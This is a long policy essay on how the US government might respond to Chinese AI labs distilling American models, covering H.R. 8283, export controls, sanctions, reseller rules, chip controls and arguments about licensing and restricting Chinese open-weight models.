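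According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, by an author from the Law Reform Institute, the assessment is valuable because the public record does not show how heavily any particular Chinese laboratory relies on distillation. Officials could compare several providers' logs with intelligence, which no outside researcher can do. They would still need a developer's training records, or a very good source inside the company, to learn how much the closed models' answers had helped.

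Proof is a harder problem for the public list. Maldonado expects the list to rest largely on what AI companies disclose, without independent checks, and wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for every name. But the bill forbids officials to publish a provider's confidential information without the provider's permission. If the public record is thin, a listed company could also challenge the evidence in court, as Xiaomi did under a different law. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the Defense Department from treating Xiaomi as a Chinese military company because the department's evidence was too weak, and the department soon removed Xiaomi from its list.

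The committee changed little in the bill except to transfer duties from the State Department to Commerce, according to IAPS, the think tank that favours government intervention. Just Security suggested in the spring that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283. If it hasn't passed by itself or as part of another bill when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

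Other proposals would help American companies defend themselves. Ohio Representative Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives) would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information in good faith about certain AI security risks. A similar Senate text (govinfo) counts some "systematic querying or automated extraction" as unauthorised access to AI. In October, members of both parties proposed that NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

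### Bessent's threat and the September advisory

On 21 July, five days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". He said the government was "finding watermarks of our U.S. large language models" in many Chinese models (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*).

If Bessent meant statistical fingerprints planted in American models' text, this could be the best evidence yet that the Chinese models were trained on that text, though it would not show who collected it. If he meant that Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, the evidence is much weaker.

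Kratsios accused Moonshot the next day, and the three agencies published their advisory in September. But by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, and the executive branch had not issued a comprehensive new policy on it (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

The advisory describes how companies can detect and resist distillation, and recommends cooperation among cloud providers, infrastructure companies and API aggregators, which sell access to many developers' models (Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*). Following this advice is voluntary. The advisory's main force as a policy comes from naming the six companies, since investors and cautious customers may avoid a company that American intelligence has accused.

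The advisory was also a trial run for the public list in H.R. 8283, and its accuracy was poor. As described earlier, the agencies said DeepSeek had trained models on American models that did not yet exist. A company facing sanctions would cite such mistakes in its defence. The advisory gave the six companies no procedure for contesting an entry, and the bill as introduced doesn't create one for its list.

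### The Entity List

Exporters need a licence to send specified American goods, software and technology to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and the department often refuses to grant one. Officials from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote if they have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or might do so. Anthropic's records on DeepSeek or MiniMax would probably meet that standard, which is far lower than the one a court would apply to a claim of trade secret theft. The case would be weaker against a developer whose only known link to the traffic was a reseller that also served unrelated customers.

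A listing can make a company's later work harder, but it can't retrieve answers that the company has already copied or weights that it has published. Even that effect on later work may be limited. Commerce added Z.ai, one of the six companies, to the list in January 2025, when it was known as Zhipu, for reasons unrelated to distillation. In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which the US government's evaluators judged probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Z.ai might have done better still without the listing, but Washington already restricts the sale of advanced chips to every Chinese company, so a listing makes less difference.

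The list also restricts only what Americans send to a company. An American start-up could keep downloading and using a listed developer's published weights, and so could an unlisted Chinese developer that wanted a teacher model. The Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology argues, in an analysis cited by Just Security, that controls on named companies can't easily stop extracted abilities from spreading through open-weight releases.

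### Blocking sanctions

Blocking sanctions are more severe. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can freeze a foreign company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. H.R. 8283 would authorise but not require these sanctions against companies identified in the assessment.

An asset freeze would hurt some companies much more than others. Alibaba has shares trading in New York and customers around the world, so a freeze would do it severe harm. DeepSeek gives its models away, charges little for its API and probably has few American assets. The same legal power is therefore a much stronger threat against Alibaba than against DeepSeek.

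Blocking sanctions would affect American companies too. According to Just Security, they would disrupt payments, hosting and licences, and raise hard questions for companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. It recommends allowing time to wind down contracts and issuing general licences so that some dealings can continue. A ban on downloading the weights might also fail in court. The 1977 Act doesn't let the president block the exchange of "informational materials". Judges relied on this exemption in 2020 when they stopped the first Trump administration from banning TikTok. No court has decided whether published weights count as informational materials.

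The president could also use the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which provides for sanctions on foreigners involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. But distillation may not be trade secret theft, and no American court has decided whether it is. IAPS proposes that Congress declare that companies identified under H.R. 8283 have engaged in activity connected to such theft. This would make sanctions easier to impose, but only by settling the legal question through legislation.

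### Customer checks and resellers

Sanctions come after the answers have left the provider's servers. Customer checks can work earlier and don't require proof of distillation, but none of the measures in the table requires companies that sell API access to verify their customers' identities. H.R. 8283 would have Commerce publish best practices, including ways to recognise networks of fraudulent accounts. If a laboratory were added to the Entity List, Just Security expects that cloud providers and API intermediaries would screen their customers for links to it, which would have some of the same effect as a verification rule.

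In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposal covered rented computing power, so it would mostly not apply to companies that sold only a finished model's outputs. A rule against extraction would have to cover model developers, cloud hosts and API intermediaries, because extractors would otherwise buy from whichever seller had the weakest checks.

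Even a complete rule would be hard to enforce against front companies and against resellers that pass the checks themselves, so it would need to require resellers to identify their own customers. American officials can't easily inspect a foreign reseller's records, but they could require providers to cut off any reseller that refuses to share them.

H.R. 8283 sets penalties for resellers, which it defines as foreign businesses that knowingly supply accounts to companies that a model's owner excludes because of their location. Services that only help people in China reach the open internet are exempt. The definition leaves out American resellers. An independent reseller in a third country might escape the blocking sanctions, which apply only to "entities of concern", but the government could still put it on the Entity List.

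A case is easier to prove against a reseller than against a developer. An investigator could buy an account from a reseller in China and check that it works, without having to show that any of the model's answers were used in training. But resellers are easy to replace, so penalties would probably raise the price of access more than they reduced the number of sellers. A higher price would still make very large campaigns to collect outputs less attractive.

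### Chip controls

Anthropic argues that extraction strengthens the case for restricting chip exports. It says Chinese developers need advanced chips to collect and use answers on a large scale. It also says their rapid progress does not prove that the controls have failed, because part of it came from American models. Reuters suggests instead that distillation could undercut the controls, since developers can draw on American models' abilities when they lack the chips to build their own (AsiaOne). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports H.R. 8283, accepts that distillation gets around the controls but treats this as a loophole for Congress to close.

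The training itself takes few chips. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 2.7 million chip-hours, and the cost of training a model rises roughly in line with the number of tokens. Lambert's highest estimate for the exchanges Anthropic reported in February was 400 billion tokens. Training a model of V3's size on all of them once would take about

$$\frac{0.4}{14.8} \times 2.7 \text{ million} \approx 73{,}000 \text{ chip-hours}$$

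or three days on 1,000 chips. Most of the computing behind the answers themselves is Anthropic's. The Chinese developer needs far more chips to train a strong base model beforehand, to run reinforcement learning afterwards and to serve the finished model to customers. Chip controls therefore restrict the work around distillation much more than distillation itself.

The formula used earlier to turn efficiency into months can test the rest of the argument. Suppose a developer's effective compute is its computing power $C$ multiplied by the gain $m$ from closed models' outputs, and grows by a factor of $g$ each year. If controls reduce $C$ by a factor of $k$, the delay in years is

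$$t = \frac{\ln(mC) - \ln(mC/k)}{\ln g} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

The delay doesn't depend on the gain $m$. At $g=10$, halving a developer's computing power delays it by 3.6 months whether or not it distils. Reuters is right that distillation offsets some of the controls' effect. If distillation triples a developer's effective compute, controls have to cut its computing power to a third to cancel the gain. But a given cut causes the same delay either way, so distillation isn't a reason to abandon controls. On this simple model, it doesn't strengthen the case for them either.

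Anthropic's argument is stronger if developers with more chips gain more from each answer. DeepSeek's experiments offer some support for this, because its larger students kept more of their teacher's ability. However, research on distillation in the strict sense found that ordinary training catches up once a developer has enough data and computing power, which suggests that well-equipped developers need a teacher less. The evidence doesn't settle which effect is larger for frontier models.

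One advantage of chip controls is that officials don't have to identify an extractor or prove anything about a model's training. But the controls apply to all of China, so they also restrict companies that may never have distilled a rival's model. Chinese companies can also get around them. IAPS cites a report that DeepSeek trained V4 in China on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, and points out that Chinese companies can rent American chips in data centres abroad. IAPS wants the Commerce Department to consider the risk of distillation when it decides on chip exports and sets policy on remote access. On 16 November 2026 Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips.

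### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The State Department reportedly sent a formal message to Beijing on 24 April, the day after NSTM-4, and told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. At the July talks in Chengdu, Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against such theft but made no concrete commitments. The offer committed China to little, because it is unclear whether distillation counts as theft under either country's law.

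Chinese critics also accuse the United States of a double standard. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that Western researchers trained Alpaca and Vicuna on text from GPT models without anyone calling it theft. Its other example is Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor, which turned out to be built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This comparison is weaker, because Moonshot had published the weights and Cursor did not need false accounts to get them. The accusation of a double standard is stronger when applied to H.R. 8283, which would penalise a Chinese company for conduct that it would not penalise in an American one.

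Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, three days after the chip announcement. Xi urged countries to keep technology development open, according to the Associated Press' *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls. Reports of the meeting mention no agreement on distillation. The meeting was the two leaders' third summit of the year, and analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from any of them.

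In October, China proposed its own export controls on AI technology. The draft would exempt technology that open-source releases have already made public and simplify licensing for other open-source exports, so it would probably not stop Chinese companies from publishing weights.

### Three proposals for enforcement

IAPS, Just Security and Fedasiuk accept distillation as a legitimate technique and want the government to punish covert extraction. They disagree mainly about how much new law this requires.

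Fedasiuk thinks the US government already has the legal powers it needs and should use them against "industrial-scale fraud". He considers a ban on distillation unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Fraud is easier to prove because false names, shared payment methods and evaded bans leave traces in a provider's own records, and officials wouldn't have to show that the answers improved a particular model. But a developer that bought answers from an independent reseller could deny any part in the fraud, and Fedasiuk expects that stopping the attacks would slow Chinese progress without ending it.

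Just Security proposes escalating in stages, starting with the Entity List and moving to blocking sanctions if the campaigns continue. It would let the president decide whether to impose sanctions, so that he can use the threat of them to bargain. A Chinese laboratory could then avoid punishment by abandoning its fraudulent accounts and making verifiable commitments. But compliance would be difficult to verify. A provider can see when a known network of accounts becomes inactive, but not whether the same laboratory has moved to another one, and few developers would open their training data to American inspectors. Threats also become less effective if nobody carries them out, and Bessent's threat had led to no listing nearly three months later.

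Just Security also proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission confirm that companies may share narrow security information about distillation, and that Congress later write that protection into law. IAPS is more cautious and proposes that the government first investigate which legal barriers exist.

IAPS proposes the most changes to H.R. 8283. Besides the clause on trade secrets, it would let agencies share information about attacks with one another, require reports at least once a year for five years instead of annually for three, and bar federal agencies from using models made by any "entity of concern". Agencies can enforce a purchasing rule without recovering any copied outputs, because they control what they buy. However, the bill defines that term to include every company based in China, so the ban would cover developers that have never distilled an American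 model. IAPS would also forbid "indirect" access. Officials could apply that fairly easily to an American product that runs on Kimi's weights, but they would have more trouble deciding whether it covers Nvidia's Nemotron models, which were trained partly on outputs from DeepSeek and MiniMax models.

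## Arguments for and against restricting the practice

Even if a government could stop unauthorised extraction, it would have to weigh the benefit against the harm to everyone else who trains models on other models' answers. The American AI industry split over this in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. NVIDIA's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), defended both open weights and distillation. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatory companies, including OpenAI, which joined late. Anthropic didn't sign. In a company statement three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation but denied wanting a ban on open-weight models.

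### The incentive to pay for research

Developing a frontier model costs billions of dollars, which the developer has to earn back by selling access. A company that trains on the model's answers avoids part of that cost, so it can charge less or give its weights away. If investors expect this to continue, they will put less money into the next model. Wildeford and Theo Bearman make the first two points, citing an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing for research since 2024. Fedasiuk raises the third when he asks whether American companies will keep funding a frontier that Chinese companies "harvest through fraud".

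The last step of the argument, that copying deters investment, is the weakest. OpenAI and Anthropic took over 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). The US agencies say extraction had by then been going on for more than a year. Investors might have committed even more without it, but copying clearly hadn't stopped them from investing. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) finds a contradiction in the version of the argument made by OpenAI's Dean Ball. It reasons that if the frontier stays valuable, companies will pay to reach it, so open weights can't also eliminate the investment.

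That reply leaves out how long a lead lasts. If copying cuts the time before a cheap equivalent appears from eight months to five, a developer loses three-eighths of the period in which it has no such rival. It probably loses a smaller share of its sales, since customers don't all switch at once and the developer may have a better model ready by then.

The incentive argument also applies to American companies that copy models. When xAI distilled OpenAI's models, it threatened OpenAI's return on its investment just as a Chinese company would. Someone who cares mainly about incentives should therefore want H.R. 8283 to cover American companies, and should not object to distillation at an agreed price.

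Fedasiuk also compares Chinese AI with China's state-backed expansion in steel, solar panels and shipbuilding. Truth on the Market calls this trade argument more plausible, but says it needs evidence that Chinese companies sell below cost and injure American ones. That case could be made without mentioning distillation.

### The security lead

Amodei says he is more concerned with military power than with lost revenue. He fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. A shortage of advanced chips holds China back, and distillation partly makes up for it, so he concludes that the United States should suppress distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes a similar argument.

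Wildeford and Bearman add evidence of military demand for Chinese open-weight models. In its procurement documents, the Chinese army asks for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Russian military developers have adapted DeepSeek and Qwen models for use in Ukraine. This evidence does not show that anything copied from Claude or GPT made the models useful to either military.

Amodei concedes that distillation can bring China "within a few months" of the American frontier but can't give it equal or better models. His worst case is a China that is ahead, so the argument needs another premise. Wildeford and Bearman argue that because AI systems increasingly do AI research, a country that is slightly ahead when this becomes routine could pull further away, and a country that has narrowed the gap starts from a better position. A few months could therefore matter enormously, though much less if AI progress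 doesn't speed up further progress in this way.

The best reply to the case for restriction is that any delay to China's progress would be temporary. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, expects China to reach advanced AI "probably within a handful of years". Supporters of restriction can accept this and still want the extra time, but they then have to explain how the United States would use it.

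### The time to prepare

A model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and the defenders who fix them. As long as only closed models have this skill, their developers can watch for misuse and let defenders use it first. Those controls end when an open-weight model acquires the skill. If distillation makes this happen sooner, restricting it gives defenders more time. Amodei accepts most of these premises. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites the British estimate that open-weight models trail by only four to seven months in cybersecurity.

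In those months, defenders have to find the flaws in their systems, write and test fixes, and get users to install them. The last step is often the slowest because, although a phone may update itself overnight, a hospital may keep an old machine running for years.

Suppose that repairs halve the number of vulnerable systems every $h$ months after closed models gain the skill, and that open-weight models follow after $L$ months. The share of systems still vulnerable at that point is

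$$2^{-L/h}$$

The table shows this share for several repair speeds, which are illustrative.

| Time for repairs to halve the number | Vulnerable after 3 months | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13% | 6% | 1% |
| 3 months | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 12 months | 84% | 79% | 67% |
| 36 months | 94% | 93% | 87% |

The fourth month protects about 10% of all systems in the second row, but only 6% in the first and 2% in the last. Systems that update quickly are mostly safe by then, and those that update slowly are mostly still exposed. A little more time helps most when $h$ is about 0.7 times the lag $L$, or two months for a three-month lag and five months for a seven-month lag.

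Stopping distillation from closed models now might gain defenders only about six weeks, on the assumptions used earlier. In the second row, adding six weeks to a three-month lag would reduce the vulnerable share from 50% to 35%, which would be worthwhile if the skill does spread through distillation. But a closed developer could give defenders the same six weeks by letting them use a new model earlier, without anyone having to catch an extractor.

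Delaying capable open-weight models can also harm defenders. The open letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own. Claude Fable 5 refuses cybersecurity tasks, so an organisation without special access to a closed model may have to wait for an open-weight one.

Amodei doubts that wide access generally helps defenders more than attackers, and biology worries him most. He thinks a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. If an open-weight model gained the dangerous skill five months into a 24-month vaccine programme, people would be exposed for 19 months. Delaying the model by another month would cut that by about 5%, which is worth having if an attack could kill millions but leaves most of the danger in place. Amodei proposes mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model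 before release, whether open or closed. He thinks China might agree to it, because a biological attack would threaten China too.

### Standard practice and competition

In Interconnects, Lambert argues that restrictions are likely to hurt the United States more than China. He thinks most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely trained on text from Claude, GPT or Gemini, and providers have seldom objected. In his view, new penalties would expose these groups to legal risks they can't bear, while Chinese companies would probably carry on.

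Hardly anyone wants to forbid the technique itself. Amodei objects to large covert operations, and H.R. 8283 would penalise only foreign companies. Lambert accepts that no bill will ban open models outright, but he worries about vague rules, and at least one draft justifies that concern. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill, which would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten named Chinese developers. The ban would also cover "derivative models", including those substantially derived from the developers' models through distillation. Nvidia's Nemotron models would again be a borderline case. A smaller developer hoping to sell to the Pentagon might avoid training on the outputs of Chinese models altogether.

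Researchers could lose the most if such rules spread beyond the Pentagon. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, said losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Lambert estimates that replacing them would take at least six months, by which time many researchers would have moved to closed platforms or other subjects.

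One argument against restricting the practice is that it would reduce competition. Few companies can develop frontier models, and their terms forbid customers to build rivals. Cheap open-weight models limit what these companies can charge, so rules that make open-weight models worse or legally risky would strengthen their position. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that such rules could amount to regulatory capture, in which regulation protects established companies from competitors.

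The argument's supporters have interests of their own. *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, by the investment firm Foundation Capital, points out that a few laboratories sell models as their product, while for everyone else a model is a cost or a building block. Many of the letter's signatories buy models or sell something that people use with them. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more people run models.

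Fedasiuk answers that the government should protect Anthropic and OpenAI from theft but not from competition. A rule against false accounts would not affect a competitor that did its own work. The argument that restrictions harm competition is therefore strongest if new developers need to train on closed models' outputs, yet several critics of restrictions also say that distillation explains little of Chinese progress. Both claims can be true, because small models gain more from learning from another model, and small companies can't spend as much as Moonshot on finding an alternative.

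### Fairness

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, argues that closed developers can't fairly forbid customers to train on their models' outputs. In remarks collected in Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026), he says these companies themselves trained, without asking permission, on as much human knowledge as they could gather. He also thinks a company oversteps when it dictates what customers may do with the answers it gives them.

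Fedasiuk replies that an American court could hold Anthropic to account, and that Anthropic paid authors $1.5 billion in a settlement, whereas no court will make Moonshot pay Anthropic. He is right that the remedies differ, but the settlement concerned pirated copies and didn't establish that developers must pay for training itself.

A better reply is that if Moonshot trains on Claude's answers, a novelist whose book was used to train Claude receives no more money. The unfairness Tan describes is a reason to pay the novelist rather than to let a second company benefit as well.

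His argument is most convincing for a customer who buys answers under their own name, and he doesn't defend the use of stolen credentials. LawAI, a legal research organisation, makes a similar distinction. It argues that the concept of theft would have no limit if every breach of a provider's terms counted, and it considers the use of false identities and the evasion of access limits the more serious legal question.

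### Dependence on a teacher

Xu suggests that the United States might stay ahead for longer by letting some distillation continue. He writes that a student model can never be more capable than its teacher, and that a company that relies on distillation has less reason to develop its own data and methods. If American companies cut it off, it would have to develop them and could become a stronger rival. Lambert sees the same trade-off in the debate over chip exports. In a related objection to export controls, a Lawfare article argues that scarcity makes Chinese companies more dependent on the state and so more willing to serve its priorities.

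The premise that a student model can't surpass its teacher is wrong as a general rule. Olmo 3 trained partly on text from Qwen3 32B and scored well above it in mathematics. Chinese companies also kept inventing methods while they were allegedly distilling. Moonshot redesigned K3's architecture, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a teacher. ByteDance's reported ban on distilling rivals' models partly tests the conclusion that companies would pull ahead if they stopped distilling, and ByteDance fell behind.

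Xu further weakens his case by expecting that Chinese companies could easily replace distilled data. If they could, forcing them to do so wouldn't strengthen them much. He also assumes that the long run matters most. If Wildeford and Bearman are right about AI speeding up AI research, a lead in the next few years could be worth more than a rival's later weakness.

### The policies compared

Each of the main proposals relies on a different belief about distillation.

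| Policy | Who gains | Who loses | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish deception but keep distillation lawful | closed developers, honest small companies | resellers, companies that use false accounts | large-scale extraction requires fraud that investigators can prove |
| License distillation to American developers | American open-weight developers and start-ups | closed developers, if the price is too low | closed teachers add something that open-weight teachers can't |
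| Ban or limit Chinese open-weight models | American model developers | start-ups and researchers who use Chinese models | the models owe their appeal to copying, and losing American users would deter it |
| Keep the strongest models off public APIs | selected customers and defenders | other customers, and the developer's own sales | the newest model teaches much more than older ones |
| Accept the spread and pay for defences | users of cheap models | closed developers, owners of systems that are slow to repair | rivals would catch up soon anyway |

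Punishing deception has the widest support. Fedasiuk and Lambert favour it, and both Amodei and the open letter call for targeted measures. Lambert would call the misconduct "jailbreaking" or "abuse" so that people don't become suspicious of all distillation. Fedasiuk wants CAISI or another independent body to learn how to verify attacks, because the evidence so far has come from the companies making the complaints. He would leave alone anyone who trains on the open web or on deliberately open models.

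Government penalties matter less if closed developers can protect themselves. In October, Anthropic introduced defences that it says left extractors with 90 to 99% less reasoning text. Zhou reports that Anthropic now charges for some malicious requests even when they return nothing usable, and that Sacks thought such defences could make immediate government intervention less necessary. But Anthropic's figure doesn't measure how much a student model learns from the remaining text, and small student models in the Oxford experiments mostly made up for missing reasoning. Anthropic also warned that extractors would move to providers with weaker protection.

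### A licence to distil

The main point of Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* is that an American developer may lawfully train on Kimi's answers but not on Claude's. It proposes that closed developers sell training rights to verified companies in the United States and allied countries. The sellers would meter and audit access, and could exclude dangerous biological and cyber skills and temporarily withhold their newest models. If no voluntary market developed, the government could make offering such access a condition of major federal AI contracts. Sequoia invests in AI companies, which would benefit from a legal and cheaper way to learn from the most advanced models.

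Tan goes further and suggests an "American distillation regime". He wants American developers to be free to train on closed models' answers as ordinary customers, despite the terms of service. He also wants the developers of closed models to keep enough of a price premium to stay in business, a balance he calls "a tightrope".

Sequoia's delay would be hard to set. If licensed access trailed the frontier by eight months, an American developer could probably get a more capable teacher by downloading the latest Kimi model. The delay would therefore have to be shorter than open models' lag behind closed ones, so closed developers would be selling rivals something close to their current product.

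Publishing the student model's weights creates another problem for licensing, because anyone in the world could then use the capabilities that one developer had paid for, including Chinese developers looking for a model whose outputs they can train on. The closed developer would want a price that covered all the sales it might lose, and few small companies could pay it. Licences would be easier to price for models that stay private or learn only a narrow skill.

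### Limits on Chinese models

In July 2026, American officials reportedly considered banning companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Later that month, a senior Republican senator warned that American companies were increasingly relying on these models despite the security risks, according to IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models* (2026). A House bill from October, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop the federal government from buying Chinese models or software built on them.

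By November the administration was discussing a milder measure that would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb says it uses few Chinese models and runs them only through American service providers. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances".

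Amodei thinks a ban on business use would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". It would probably also do little to deter distillation, since a developer earns nothing directly from downloads of its weights. American start-ups would bear much of the burden. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* adds that restrictions would stop American researchers from examining models that remained available to everyone else.

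The better reasons for limiting Chinese models have little to do with distillation. Sequoia notes that nobody can prove from the weights alone that a model has no backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. It also cites reports that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to their best models. Neither risk depends on whether Moonshot trained its models on Claude's outputs. Fedasiuk favours a label that states which base model a service uses and where it processes customers' data, because he thinks many customers don't know. A label would let banks and defence contractors avoid the risk while keeping the models available to other users, such as students.

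### Restricted release and acceptance

Keeping the strongest models off public APIs works only if people can't get around the restrictions. Fedasiuk notes that hobbyists on the chat service Discord gained access to Anthropic's most restricted model before its public release. Xu expects limited releases to change little, because only some Chinese companies rely on distillation. Training on the outputs of older models that are still on sale may also work nearly as well. A better reason to hold a model back is that it gives selected defenders time, though researchers and small companies outside that group can't use the model.

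Tan said "I would do nothing" when asked about distillation. CEPA also argues for accepting that both democratic and authoritarian governments will have advanced AI. Acceptance could still involve a lot of public spending. Fedasiuk, who also wants sanctions, proposes that the Pentagon commit in advance to buying services for American open-weight models, and that a national research programme give their developers computing power. A government task force put the cost of that programme at $2.6 billion over six years, not counting any addition for open weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes protecting open weights with a legal safe harbour.

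Better American models would reduce dependence on China but wouldn't fix a hospital's computers. Accepting that capabilities will spread works best when defenders can deal with the dangers in a few months, as they can with flaws in software that updates itself. For old equipment and engineered viruses, governments would have to pay for replacements, vaccines and protective gear years before any model, open or closed, had the dangerous capability.
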